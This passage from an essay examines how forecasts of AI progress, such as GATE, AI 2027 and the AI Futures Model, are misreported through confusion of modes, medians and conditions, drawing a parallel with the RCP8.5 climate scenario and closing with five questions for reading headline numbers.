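The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* similarly treated GATE's default result of 23% world growth in 2027. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin introduced it as what the model "projects", asked each other how likely it was, and settled on about one in a thousand. They repeatedly said 27% instead of 23%, perhaps because the year was 2027.

Epoch AI had said that GATE's results weren't its forecasts, so the one-in-a-thousand estimate doesn't contradict it. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the personal views of Ege Erdil, who helped write the GATE paper. His median date for full automation is 2040, and he sees only about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

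Benzell and Fradkin had a better objection, though. They tried the online version of the model with the most pessimistic settings it would accept, and world growth still reached 10% in 2030. When Fradkin narrowed the range of computation over which automation happens, from the default setting of 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved only from 2027 to 2028. A default setting is harmless if users can easily replace it with one that gives an ordinary future. If almost every permitted setting gives extraordinary growth within a few years, the model does in effect make a prediction, whatever its documentation says. (They tried a handful of settings by hand, so this is suggestive, not a proper test.)

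By the end, they rejected GATE as a way to predict growth, but Fradkin valued it as a bridge between technologists and economists. He also pointed out that many people at Epoch AI expect takeoff to last closer to 30 years than two.

### What the year in *AI 2027* stood for

Readers of *AI 2027* had more reason to think they were reading a prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their best guess and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. But they have described the year 2027 in several ways.

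Alexander wrote in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The others had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland said in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by publication basically everyone on the team saw it as one of the most likely years.

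All of these can be true at once. In this invented forecast, the chances add up slowly because AI might take decades:

| Year AI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 13% | 50% |
| 2030–2034 | 25% | 75% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 25% | – |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AI arrives after 2027. A journalist who reported the mode in one article and the median in the next would announce a delay of more than two years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

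### The "delay" of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, news reports differed on how Kokotajlo's forecast had changed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030. But *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), apparently a blog's copy of an article in the magazine Inc., reported that he forecast superintelligence in 2034.

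AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the errors by outlet. Several outlets had compared the year the group previously considered most likely with a new date calculated by setting every parameter to its median. Several had also mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's own, although those dates were calculated with Lifland's parameters. Some implied that the group had originally been confident about 2027.

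A fair comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic both times. These are the two forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), counting a year without a month as the middle of that year:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

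Both had moved their forecasts later, but by much less than the seven years between 2027 and 2034. Kokotajlo had already made most of his change by November, when he was saying "around 2030". In April, the AI Futures Project reported that his median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The Inc. copy also says Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world in April 2027, a worse error that no choice of statistic can explain. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Lifland says the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. He puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

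### Subtracting one date from another

In the interview, Lifland warned against calculating takeoff duration by subtracting the median forecast date of one milestone from that of the next. His median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

For example, suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to take 2, 5 or 9 years, and the step from there to TED-AI is equally likely to take 0.5, 1 or 6 years. The table gives the nine equally likely arrival times for TED-AI.

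| Automated Coder arrives after | Step takes 0.5 years | Step takes 1 year | Step takes 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 years | 5.5 | 6 | 11 |
| 9 years | 9.5 | 10 | 15 |

The median of the nine later dates is 8 years away, and the median for the Automated Coder is 5. The difference between these medians is 3 years, although the median step between the two milestones takes 1 year. The few very long steps delay the later median much more than they change the median step.

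Mistaking a model's output for a forecaster's belief can add to the error. In January 2026, Lifland's own median date for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. Subtracting the model's dates therefore gives a gap about three years longer than the one between Lifland's own dates.

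Even a forecaster's own number can be out of date. In the interview published in August, Lifland gave 2032 for the Automated Coder, but his median in that month's update was January 2030. He had evidently recorded the interview before April, because he said the group's last official update hadn't taken Claude Opus 4.6 into account.

### Whether the November condition survived

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitted that assumption.

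The report on 凤凰网 kept the condition in its text and named the right milestone in its headline. English-language commentary was less careful. Tadepalli correctly gave the group's 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, but then shortened it to a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, without mentioning a slowdown in that sentence. A 35% chance is hardly a prediction that something will happen, and superintelligence, as the group defines it, is well beyond TED-AI. Introducing a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", also without the condition. Kokotajlo may have put it that way himself, but Patel had been more careful a few paragraphs earlier, where he gave a chance above 50% of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

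Dropping this condition matters because Lifland and colleagues published the forecast partly to argue for a pause. If companies paused and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, the forecast without its condition would wrongly appear to have failed.

### A precedent from climate science

Climate researchers have dealt with a similar shift in meaning for years. RCP8.5 is the highest of four greenhouse-gas pathways that modellers prepared for the 2013–14 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters explained in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers, policymakers and journalists had presented it as the likely result of business as usual. Hausfather and Peters wrote that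 reaching it would take a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They expected about 3 °C of warming under existing policies, compared with nearly 5 °C in RCP8.5.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario's, and considered RCP8.5 the best match for existing and announced policies up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that this depended on high assumed land-use emissions, and that expected fossil fuel emissions were well below the scenario's.

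Even a close match up to 2020 is little evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most late in the century. Similarly, even if events have closely followed *AI 2027* so far, that is little evidence about its takeoff, which they haven't yet reached.

Keywan Riahi and colleagues helped create the confusion about RCP8.5 when they presented the scenario in 2011 and called it a relatively conservative "business as usual" case. To remedy this, Hausfather and Peters proposed labelling it an unlikely worst case wherever it appears and showing more plausible scenarios next to it.

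### The modellers' share

Takeoff modellers could do the same but have been slow to. Lifland accepts that the name *AI 2027* helped fix attention on the year more than the team had anticipated, though he thinks many people rightly learned from it that AI could advance quickly. The group's next scenario is called *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo says a footnote stated from the start that his median was later than 2027. But the foreword didn't explain until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, that 2027 was only the most likely year.

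Default settings also influence what people report. The AI Futures Model website said whose parameters it was using, but many journalists missed or ignored this. The group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. That should prevent the misattribution, but visitors still see a model's output first, and it may differ from what Kokotajlo believes. Showing a range first, with the forecaster's own median marked on it, would probably help more.

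Journalists invented the claim of an apocalypse in April 2027, but the modellers are partly to blame for the confusion between modes and medians. The AI Futures Project concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

### How to read a headline number

Five questions catch most of these errors:

1. What are the start and end points? With only one of them, the number is a date, not a duration.
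2. Does it measure what AI could do, or what AI in use has changed?
3. What conditions does the forecast depend on?
4. How wide is the range, and is the number its median, its most likely value or its fast end?
5. Did a model calculate the number, or is it what a forecaster believes after adjusting for the model's flaws?

The headline of Croxton (2026) begins *‘I was seriously wrong’* and continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". It appeared nine days after Lifland and colleagues' update, the natural forecast to compare it with.

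| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Start and end | There is an end point but no start, so this is a date. The update's milestone for 2027 is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes before superintelligence. |
| Capability or impact | Capability. Such a system could exist inside one company while most workplaces carry on as before. |
| Conditions | None in the headline. The update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. |
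| Range | "As soon as" gives only the fast end. The update puts TED-AI at 35–65% by the end of 2027, so superintelligence by then can't be more likely than that. |
| Output or belief | The 35–65% is the forecasters' own belief, not a raw model output. |

The headline isn't false, since "may" covers a wide range of probabilities. A more informative version would be "Forecasters think AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers next year, unless developers deliberately slow down".
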